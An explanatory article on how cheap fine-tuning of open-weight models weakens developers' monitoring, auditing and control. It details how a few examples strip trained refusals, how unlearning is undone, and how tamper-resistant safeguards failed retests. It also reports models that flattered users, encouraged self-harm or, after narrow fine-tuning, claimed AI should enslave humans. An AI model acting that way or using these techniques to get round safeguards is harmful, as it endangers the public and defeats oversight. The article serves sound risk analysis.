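# How easier fine-tuning could make AI models with dangerous capabilities harder to oversee

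## Open weights, fine-tuning and the three parts of oversight

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the numbers that it learned in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and so change how it behaves after its developer has released it. Most people do this for ordinary reasons, such as making a model that handles a minority language, drafts contracts or writes up medical notes. The concern is models that can, or nearly can, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that such models may become harder to oversee as fine-tuning gets easier.

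Open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, a page on the OECD's AI site. The best open models were also less than a year behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer, on prominent tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

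### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A model of this sort is a network of simple processing units in layers, and a weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model's output is wrong, over a huge number of examples. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has about 117 billion weights, stored in a file of about 61 gigabytes. The file fits on a laptop's disk, and the model runs on a single data-centre chip.

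Whoever downloads that file gets the result of expensive training for free. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, typically over weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. OpenAI's larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, or about 240 years on a single chip.

Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and adjusts them using a smaller set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier (the person or organisation that alters the model) supplies examples of what the model should produce. For example, a hospital group might fine-tune a general model on many X-ray images paired with radiologists' findings so that it reads new images better. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts at a task and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The model might write a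 short program, for instance, and earn a reward if a second program finds that it runs correctly. Chan and colleagues expected people with few resources to choose supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning that depends on human or AI feedback involves several stages and expensive data.

A modifier can also merge the weights of two models, or compress a model by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Any model made from released weights in these ways is a derivative, and a derivative can have derivatives of its own.

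The term "open-weight" implies less openness than the more familiar "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. Outsiders can therefore study all of a model's weights without knowing what data and code produced them.

### What a model can do and what it will refuse

A capability is something a model can be made to do, whether or not it does it on request. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. One is trained refusal, in which developers train a model to turn down harmful requests. Others are filters, which screen requests and answers, and access rules, which limit who may use a model. Trained refusal is part of the weights, so it is included when someone downloads them, while filters and access rules are separate. A developer can publish a filter alongside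 the weights, but the user has to choose to run it.

A model's refusal is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests in which a Meta model refused a dangerous request with its safeguards in place and answered it after someone removed them.

Oversight can go wrong in two ways. A tester may ask a model dangerous questions, collect refusals and report that the model is safe, having measured its inclination but not its capability. Or a more careful tester may get past the refusals and correctly report that the model lacks the ability, but then someone trains the ability in, and the report no longer describes the model in use. Chan and colleagues thought that removing safeguards was likely to be extremely cheap, but they were much less sure that malicious groups could find the data to add new abilities.

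When OpenAI released its open models, it trained the public versions to refuse harmful requests. It measured capability separately, both on the larger model as released and on private versions that its staff had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the fine-tuning. For biology, staff used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cyberattack, they trained it on hacking exercises. OpenAI concluded that neither the released model nor the fine-tuned versions reached the level that the company calls "High". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, applies the same principle to open-weight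 models in general. It holds that they should be assessed on the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning.

### Monitoring, auditing and control

Oversight of a model has three parts. Monitoring means seeing who runs or alters it, and for what purpose. Auditing means testing what it can do. Control means being able to restrict, correct or withdraw it. These parts depend on one another. An audit that finds a dangerous ability achieves little if nobody can restrict the model, and overseers cannot restrict a version they do not know exists.

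Suppose someone wants a model to write code that breaks into a company's servers, and plans to fine-tune it on examples of such code. They can use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and which customers access over the internet, or they can download an open-weight model, then fine-tune and run it themselves.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded copy | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
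| Getting the model | The provider can check who the customer is and refuse an account | Anyone can fetch the file; the download site can count downloads | Monitoring of users, control over access |
| Fine-tuning it | The provider can screen the training data, and it holds the altered model | The work happens on a machine that the modifier owns or rents | Monitoring of changes, auditing of the derivative |
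| Sending the request | A filter can block it, and the provider can keep a record | There is no filter and no record unless the user sets one up | Monitoring of use, control over requests |
| Getting the answer | The model may refuse, and a second filter can stop the answer | The model may refuse, if that training has survived | Control over answers |
| Afterwards | The provider can close the account and change the model for everyone | The developer can publish a corrected version, which the user can ignore | Control over the model itself |

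No later effort can repair the problem in the last row. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger of its open models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A download site can remove a model, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes as useful because it slows the spread, but existing copies keep working. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse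 of open-weight models as a problem that countries share.

Open weights both help and hinder auditing. Outsiders can usually only send questions to a hosted model and read the answers. With the weights, they can also examine the model's internals and fine-tune it themselves to find out how dangerous it could become. The UK AI Security Institute rates such full-access audits among the two most important techniques for open-weight models. But an audit of the developer's release does not cover fine-tuned versions, which have different weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm that a file is the one its developer published before they test how it behaves, since good behaviour in tests does not establish which model they have.

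The hosted column could overstate how well hosted models are overseen, because every entry describes what a provider can do, and providers do not always do it well. Tse and colleagues point out that customers have used providers' fine-tuning services to override the safety training of hosted models, and that providers see little of what people do with the answers. Still, a provider that discovers a gap can close it for every customer.

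Some oversight is still possible after a model has been downloaded. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its staff can install filters, keep records and test the model before use. Microsoft and NVIDIA want companies to do this because safeguards that a provider runs are, in their words, "no longer universally enforceable". This works when the person running the model wants the safeguards, but the would-be intruder controls his own filters and can leave them out.

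### The 2023 thesis and what it means by hazard

Chan, Bucknall and their co-authors Herbie Bradley and David Krueger argue that fine-tuning downloadable models is getting cheaper. They add that its cost is getting easier to share, because people can pool their machines or combine models they have trained separately. In their view, both trends may increase hazard, partly by helping malicious users and partly by producing more potentially dangerous models than anyone can properly oversee.

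"Hazard" has a technical meaning here. Chan and colleagues use a standard decomposition:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. Exposure is the extent to which people come into contact with those sources, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer when they do. The paper deals only with hazard, so its claim is narrower than it may sound. If the hazard from AI-assisted hacking doubled while better defences halved vulnerability, the thesis would be right about hazard, but the risk would be unchanged. The four authors wrote in 2023 that the hazards had not yet materialised.

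### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Lists of dangerous capabilities differ, but OpenAI's list and the framework by Tse and colleagues both include help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI also tracks the ability of AI to improve itself. The framework also covers large-scale persuasion and loss of control, but its analysis of open-weight risks leaves out loss of control for lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

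A handful of users could do great damage with these capabilities, so a safeguard that stops 99 people in 100 is inadequate against nerve gas, even though it would work well against spam. The person who gets past the safeguard doesn't need to be skilled, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

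It is clearer how much current models would help with cyberattacks than with biological or chemical weapons. In 2023 Chan and colleagues judged that the models of the day did not seem useful for chemical attacks, and their argument concerned later generations. By 2025 several developers were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it remains hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

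The same assessment reports that criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI for cyberattacks. It also describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said in October 2026 that hackers had used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, against organisations in 14 countries. Removing cyber capability from a model has a drawback, because defenders need the same skill to find and fix flaws that attackers use to find and exploit them. Some developers have still begun to reduce it. Tencent, for example, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026.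 If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, the reduction lasts only until someone has the means and the data to train the ability back in.

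## Why fine-tuning has become cheap, and what still makes it costly

Chan and colleagues base their thesis on two trends, which they call cost reduction and cost sharing. Sharing can be worthwhile even if it raises the total cost, because each person pays only a fraction. Costs have already fallen a long way. In the second half of 2026, a modifier could fine-tune the larger of OpenAI's two open models on a few thousand examples for under ten dollars. Good data, skill and the hardware for the largest models still cost far more.

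### Training a small correction

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small correction to add to them:

W = W₀ + BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The modifier trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and r = 16, that is 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 numbers, or roughly 0.4% of the about 67.1 million in the full matrix.

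The number r, known as the rank, limits what the correction can do. With r = 16, A picks out 16 features of the signal that enters the layer, and B turns each of them into a change in the layer's output. The changes can be any size, but the correction can only be a combination of those 16. Most new tasks don't require changing everything about a model at once, though LoRA would work badly on any that did. In the original experiments on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, LoRA trained about one ten-thousandth as many numbers as full fine-tuning and, as Chan and colleagues report, appeared to perform about as well.

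LoRA also works on a newer design, in which a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three such models, with 20 to 30 billion weights, on mathematics problems and on sorting users' requests by intent. The models averaged 69.1% on the two tasks with r = 2 in each expert's matrices, and 68.5% with r = 1, the smallest correction possible.

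A small correction can hold only a limited amount of information. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) summarises research by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that sells fine-tuning as a service, which found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the correction covers all the model's layers and has room for the information in the training data. Continuing a model's pretraining on a very large body of new text exceeds that capacity. A modifier therefore loses little by using LoRA to teach a style, a format or a skill from some thousands of examples, but may have to train all the weights to teach a whole field from a library of documents.

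### Fitting the model into memory

LoRA mainly saves memory. The usual training algorithm, Adam, needs about 16 bytes for every weight it trains. Two bytes hold the weight, two hold its gradient (the adjustment computed from the latest examples), four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold two running averages of past gradients. For a model with 70 billion weights, that comes to 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each before the model had processed any text.

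Weights that stay fixed need no gradient, no precise copy and no running averages. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks them by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, which takes fewer bits to store. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same weights take up 35 gigabytes. Fixed weights still work fairly well after this rounding, but it would erase the tiny adjustments made during training, so the modifier keeps the LoRA correction at higher precision. If the correction has 0.4% as many numbers as the model, it needs about 4 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The total is about 40 gigabytes plus some overhead for intermediate results, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

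Researchers first published this combination in 2023, and Chan and colleagues say it reduces memory use by a factor of 15. The arithmetic above gives a factor of 28, but it leaves out the memory needed for intermediate results.

Other methods save memory but are slower or harder to use. Offloading keeps most of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which costs less than memory on the chip, and fetches one layer at a time. Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm, doesn't store Adam's running averages. Chan and colleagues warn that it is brittle and that a modifier can use a lot of time and computing power finding the right size for each adjustment.

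### How little computing a run takes

A rule of thumb gives the training compute for a model of this kind:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When the model processes a token, it performs two operations for each weight, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations for each weight.

Pretraining a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so pretraining uses about 1.5 million times as much compute. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 500 years to do the pretraining and about three hours to do the fine-tuning. This gap matters for laws that set thresholds based on training compute.

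The run takes little computing mainly because the dataset is small. LoRA accounts for very little of the gap. It skips calculating gradients for the fixed weights, which lowers the six operations to about four. That agrees with a test Huynh reports, in which a team at Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, matched full fine-tuning using LoRA with about two-thirds of the computing.

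Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Huynh observes that generating these attempts can cost more than the training itself.

### What training services charge

Someone modifying a model doesn't need to own or rent chips. With Tinker, a service Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, customers supply the data and choose the training method, and the company runs the hardware. The company dropped the waiting list that December and let anyone sign up, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. The table gives Huynh's figures for Tinker's prices from 17 July 2026, and the cost of a 10-million-token run calculated from them.

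| Model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of training on 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $4.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's larger open model) | $0.74 | $7.40 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $4.84 | $48 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $6.60 | $66 |

Test runs and failed attempts add to the cost. Huynh mentions a published tutorial in which someone trained the smallest of these models four times over on 7,244 examples and spent about $25, including failed attempts. New customers got $150 of credit, so that project would have cost them nothing.

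Renting a chip can be cheaper still. Huynh estimates that it costs nine cents per million tokens for a model with 8 billion weights, on a chip that rents for $1.30 an hour. He was writing for Beam, a company that rents out chips and competes with Tinker. His estimate assumes that the customer keeps the chip busy and already has working code. He concedes that Tinker is usually cheaper for someone who trains only now and then.

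Tinker can charge so little for very large models because it offers only LoRA. One copy of the original weights stays in memory and serves many customers at once, each of whom trains a separate small correction to them. These customers share the cost of the model without knowing of one another, whereas Chan and colleagues in 2023 described cost sharing only among people who deliberately pool their resources.

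The price of fine-tuning per token doesn't always fall. In July 2026 Tinker raised most of its training prices by about 10% and its prices for generating text by about 50%, citing the rising cost of computing. The price of training OpenAI's larger model rose by 42%. But fine-tuning still costs so little that even doubling the price would deter hardly anyone, and the models that customers can fine-tune for that money keep getting better.

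### Examples written by other models

Writing the training data can cost far more than training on it. A dataset of ten million tokens is about 7.5 million words. If specialists wrote 1,000 words an hour and charged $100 an hour, the dataset would cost $750,000, more than ten thousand times as much as the most expensive run in the table.

Synthetic data, meaning examples written by another model, can greatly reduce that cost. *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's announcement of its largest open-weight model, lists a price of $15 per million output tokens, so 10 million tokens cost $150.

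How well cheap fine-tuning works depends on what the modifier wants to teach. Chan and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023 and found some studies in which training on synthetic data damaged models and others in which it improved them. Researchers also disagreed about training small models on the answers of larger ones. Critics thought the small model copied the larger one's manner without becoming more accurate. Chan and colleagues expected synthetic data to get better with time, and developers have since used it in serious products. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its own model, Inkling. The company evidently found the data worth using, but we can't tell from this how much it improved Inkling.

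### Sharing the cost

Decentralised training uses computers in different places, with different owners, to train one model. This is difficult because chips in a data centre constantly exchange gradients over very fast links, and ordinary internet connections are far slower. Engineers can compress the data machines exchange, or allocate the work so that machines connected by slow links exchange less. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment with the second method in which training over a network 100 times slower took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a data centre.

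An ordinary fine-tuning run gains nothing from pooling computers, since a job that takes three hours on one chip doesn't need more machines. Pooling makes more sense for reinforcement learning, because machines can generate attempts at a task separately and send back only the results. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to make INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, by further training an existing open-weight model on contributors' computers connected over the internet.

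Chan and colleagues also suggested that a collective might pool more computing power than the largest AI companies own and train a model to match theirs. That looks much harder. A thousand people with one data-centre chip each would need six months for the pretraining run worked out above, even if their machines communicated perfectly. With the slowdown from the experiment, they would need 10 to 21 months, and it is a big assumption that the slowdown would stay the same for a much larger run. They would also need enough memory to hold the model and a way to handle people dropping out.

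Merging is simpler. Suppose that two people start from the same weights W₀, and that one trains the model to write good Swahili and the other to summarise court judgments. Each ends up with a set of changes, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. In the simplest form of merging, someone adds both to the original:

W = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

The resulting model may be able to summarise judgments in Swahili, even though nobody had any Swahili summaries to train it on. Chan and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2022, that combined a language and a task in this way. Adding the two sets of changes takes almost no computing, but it only works if both models derive from the same original model, and the changes can interfere with each other. Chan and colleagues thought it plausible but "still highly speculative" that merging expert models in, say, programming and biology could produce one broadly capable model.

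Corrections are also easy to share. At two bytes per number, a LoRA correction for the 70-billion-weight model would take up about half a gigabyte, while the full model takes up 140. Once one person has paid for the training, anyone with the original weights can download the correction and add it to them.

### Data and skill as barriers

The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle for dangerous capabilities than these prices suggest, because a model can't write training examples with steps it doesn't know, and a novice can't tell whether the steps it does write are right. The obstacle is smaller when the modifier can easily check the model's answers. For example, a modifier can have a model generate thousands of programs for breaking into a server, try them on a test machine, and train on the ones that work. Checking instructions for growing a pathogen requires a laboratory, so the data barrier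 is likely to be lower for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Some chemistry tasks are easy to mark. One of Tinker's early users, a laboratory at Stanford University, trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model to turn the systematic names of chemicals into formulas, which a computer can check instantly. According to VentureBeat, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 15% to 50%. But making a compound takes much more than knowing its formula, and practical laboratory skill is much harder to mark.

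Skill in fine-tuning also matters. Li and colleagues found that average scores on their two tasks ranged from 39.4% to 68.5% depending on the method used. Where in the model the correction went also mattered, though less. When they confined it to the attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another), the models scored 7 percentage points lower on the tasks than when they put it in the experts. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, also fell by 10 points, compared with 3 when the correction was in the experts. A beginner who chose badly could end up with a model that performs poorly on the new task and has lost much of its general ability.

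This barrier is getting lower, partly because of studies like that one. The community had no systematic recipe for mixture-of-experts models, so Li and colleagues produced default settings that anyone can copy. Services handle running many chips together and recovering when one fails. AI agents can also do part of the job. PostTrainBench tests this by giving an agent small pretrained models to improve by itself. Moonshot reports a score of 36.6 for Kimi K3 and 41.4 for Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from the American company Anthropic. Neither model is close to mastering the task, but a modifier with little experience could already hand a good deal of routine work to such an agent.

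### The size of the largest models

Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the model in the examples above. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. Anyone can download them, but using them is harder.

Memory is the main obstacle to fine-tuning Kimi K3. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning would take about 45,000 gigabytes, or 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. LoRA would avoid most of that, but quantization can't help much further, because Moonshot already publishes the weights at 4 bits, and they still occupy about 1,400 gigabytes. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips with fast links between them, but that is for serving many users efficiently, and the model can run on fewer. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists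 a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible, and a server of that type has eight chips with about 2,300 gigabytes in total. A company or university could buy such a server, but it is far too expensive for a hobbyist.

The arithmetic is much less of a problem than fitting the whole model into memory, which is most of the difficulty. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, so about 104 billion of its weights are active at a time. Applying the rule of thumb to only the active weights gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for fine-tuning K3 on 10 million tokens, only about 50% more than for the 70-billion-weight model.

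Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. That seems right for people who work on their own machines, but it is less convincing now that a service can host the model for anyone with a dataset and a credit card. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, offered a trillion-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, when it opened to the public, and has since added Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, now its largest model.

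Using a service brings back an intermediary, which can screen what customers train. That protection ends when the training does, because Tinker lets customers export their corrections and run them elsewhere. A small model can run on a single rented chip, but a model the size of K3 needs a server like Dell's or another company willing to run the altered model.

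## What fine-tuning can change in a released model, and how far safeguards resist it

What a few dollars of fine-tuning can achieve depends on what the model has already learned. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes tens of examples, but teaching it a subject absent from its pretraining data can take hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text, and perhaps more. Fine-tuning can affect the safety of a released model in four ways.

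| Change | Example | Training data it takes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops refusing | It answers questions about nerve agents that it used to turn down | Ten to a hundred examples | Many experiments, on small and large models |
| An existing ability comes out | A model that seemed to have forgotten virology answers virology questions again | Dozens to hundreds of training steps | Many experiments, most of them with harmless test questions standing in for dangerous ones |
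| The model gains a new ability | A model that has read almost nothing about virology learns it | Possibly hundreds of millions of tokens, which specialists may have to write or select | A few controlled experiments, on small models |
| Safety training wears away by accident | A company's customer-service model starts answering dangerous questions | Fifty to a thousand ordinary examples | Several experiments |

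A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after the model has processed a batch of examples.

An earlier audit goes out of date when fine-tuning adds an ability to the model, but not when it only removes refusals that the testers had already bypassed. If the model already had an ability that the testers failed to bring out, the audit was wrong from the start.

### Removing refusals

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train a model to behave safely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely undid that training with ten to a hundred examples. They did this to a small Llama 2 model, whose weights Meta had published, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training.

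The team tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's published lists of forbidden uses. The altered models would carry out nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the training examples hadn't covered. A second set of ten examples also worked, even though it contained no explicitly toxic content, so a training service that screens its customers' data for harmful text could let it through.

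Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with few examples because the model already learned how to answer during pretraining. Safety training only made it less willing to do so, so the examples don't have to teach it anything about the subject.

### How much the refusals hold back

Both of those models are now obsolete, but the same thing happens with much larger ones. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, before and after removing their safeguards. They wanted to know how useful each model would be to someone with bad intentions, which depends on the knowledge it contains and whether it will answer.

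They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are relevant to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Because the questions are harmless, models rarely refuse them. To measure willingness, they put 283 dangerous questions about biological weapons to each model and had another model judge whether it complied. Then they multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

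The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability without safeguards minus the same figure with them.

As released, the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion weights, got 85% of the test questions right and complied with 3% of the dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 51 examples, it still got 85% of the test questions right but complied with 80% of the dangerous requests, which gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference between the two results, 0.65, and all of it comes from the change in compliance.

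The next table applies the same calculation to results from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* for five Llama models. Fine-tuning barely changed their accuracy, so the table gives only the accuracy measured afterward.

| Llama 3 model (weights) | Accuracy | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Capability as released | Capability after fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
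| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between a model's scores before and after fine-tuning widens as models get larger. This is broadly right, but the 70-billion-weight Llama model breaks the pattern because it already complied with 18% of the requests before fine-tuning. In the Qwen family, the gap widens partly because larger models refuse more often. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights complied with 75% of dangerous requests as released, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove and raised its score only from 0.50 to 0.53. The one with 72 billion weights refused much more often, and its score rose from 0.18 to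 0.77. A malicious user would end up with the fine-tuned model's capability, which roughly doubles from the smallest Llama model to the largest.

I'd be wrong to take a score of 0.68 to mean that the model can give 68% of the help a bioweapons programme needs.

Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The smallest Llama model scored 57%, which is not far above that. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy and warn that it may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning is more reliable, since most of these faults affect both scores equally.

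Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning also makes its other answers somewhat worse. On harmless trivia questions, the answer quality of the 1-billion-weight Llama model fell from 80% to 58%, while that of the 405-billion-weight model fell only from 97% to 92%, so someone who wants a capable model loses the least. Another method, which edits the weights directly without training, left the 70-billion-weight model complying with 99% of the dangerous requests and answering trivia as well as before.

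### When safety training wears away by accident

People can weaken a model's safeguards through fine-tuning without meaning to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on popular datasets of ordinary, useful tasks, and the models became more likely to answer harmful requests, though less so than after deliberate attacks. The researchers suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its training to be harmless.

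The later experiments found larger effects. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals. The largest Llama model's compliance with dangerous requests still rose from 3% to 77%, and with only 50 such examples it rose to 60%. The 8-billion-weight model's compliance rose to 86% after training on the 1,000 safe examples, compared with 73% after training on harmful ones. Forgetting seems the better explanation here, because examples that include refusals would not obviously teach a model to comply more.

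Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a study aid for secondary-school pupils. The company trusts the original developer's safety training and doesn't test the model's safety again. The model teaches well, so nobody notices that it now answers questions it should refuse. If the company publishes the fine-tuned model, a malicious user can download a model with weakened safeguards without doing any fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues list this weakening of safeguards among the accident risks of open-weight models, separately from deliberate misuse.

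Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), cited by Dombrowski and colleagues, Betley, Tan and their co-authors trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked about topics unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause. A tester who checked such a model only on programming would miss most of what had changed.

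### Unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might try to remove the dangerous knowledge instead. Unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains the model to change the internal signals that hazardous text produces while leaving those for harmless text as they were.

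Circuit breaking works well against someone who only asks the model questions. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to a model with 6.9 billion weights, and it cut the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology with little effect on its general knowledge. But the protection quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. They had not chosen the articles to teach hazardous biology, so the most likely explanation is that most of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

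O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. On this account, a model trained to unlearn virology would still contain the knowledge, and a small amount of further training can undo its training not to use it.

The same explanation suggests that a released model may have abilities that nobody has yet seen. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning models on a few examples, or having them reason for longer, has raised their performance well above their results in standard tests. Researchers don't know how much of this hidden capability current open-weight models have.

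### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning. In the best-known method, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer first applies a form of unlearning. The developer then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover the unlearned knowledge, and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard withstands these attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks its developers tried, and claims in its abstract that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning".

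A second method, Representation Noising (RepNoise), pushes the model's internal signals for harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the developers' own model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them instead of keeping the original fixed order. They did five runs with different random orders and compared the most successful one with a model that had no protection. At two of the settings, the protected model was almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The originally reported result was within the range of the five runs, so it was genuine, but it came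 from a single order of the data.

TAR also failed when its tests were repeated with different random orders. Both defences were sensitive to other small changes, such as using different software for the same fine-tuning or wording the test questions slightly differently.

Chance matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a developer's average test result is a poor guide to the best result an attacker can get. Suppose a fine-tuning run has a 20% chance of breaking a safeguard. A developer who tests it once will probably see it hold, but an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of breaking it. Each attempt may cost only a few dollars.

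Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims about such defences, but do not conclude that the defences are worthless. They compare this with how testers certify safes. One common rating means only that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a developer could claim that a model's safeguard withstands a stated amount of fine-tuning by stated methods, but not that it makes the model safe to release.

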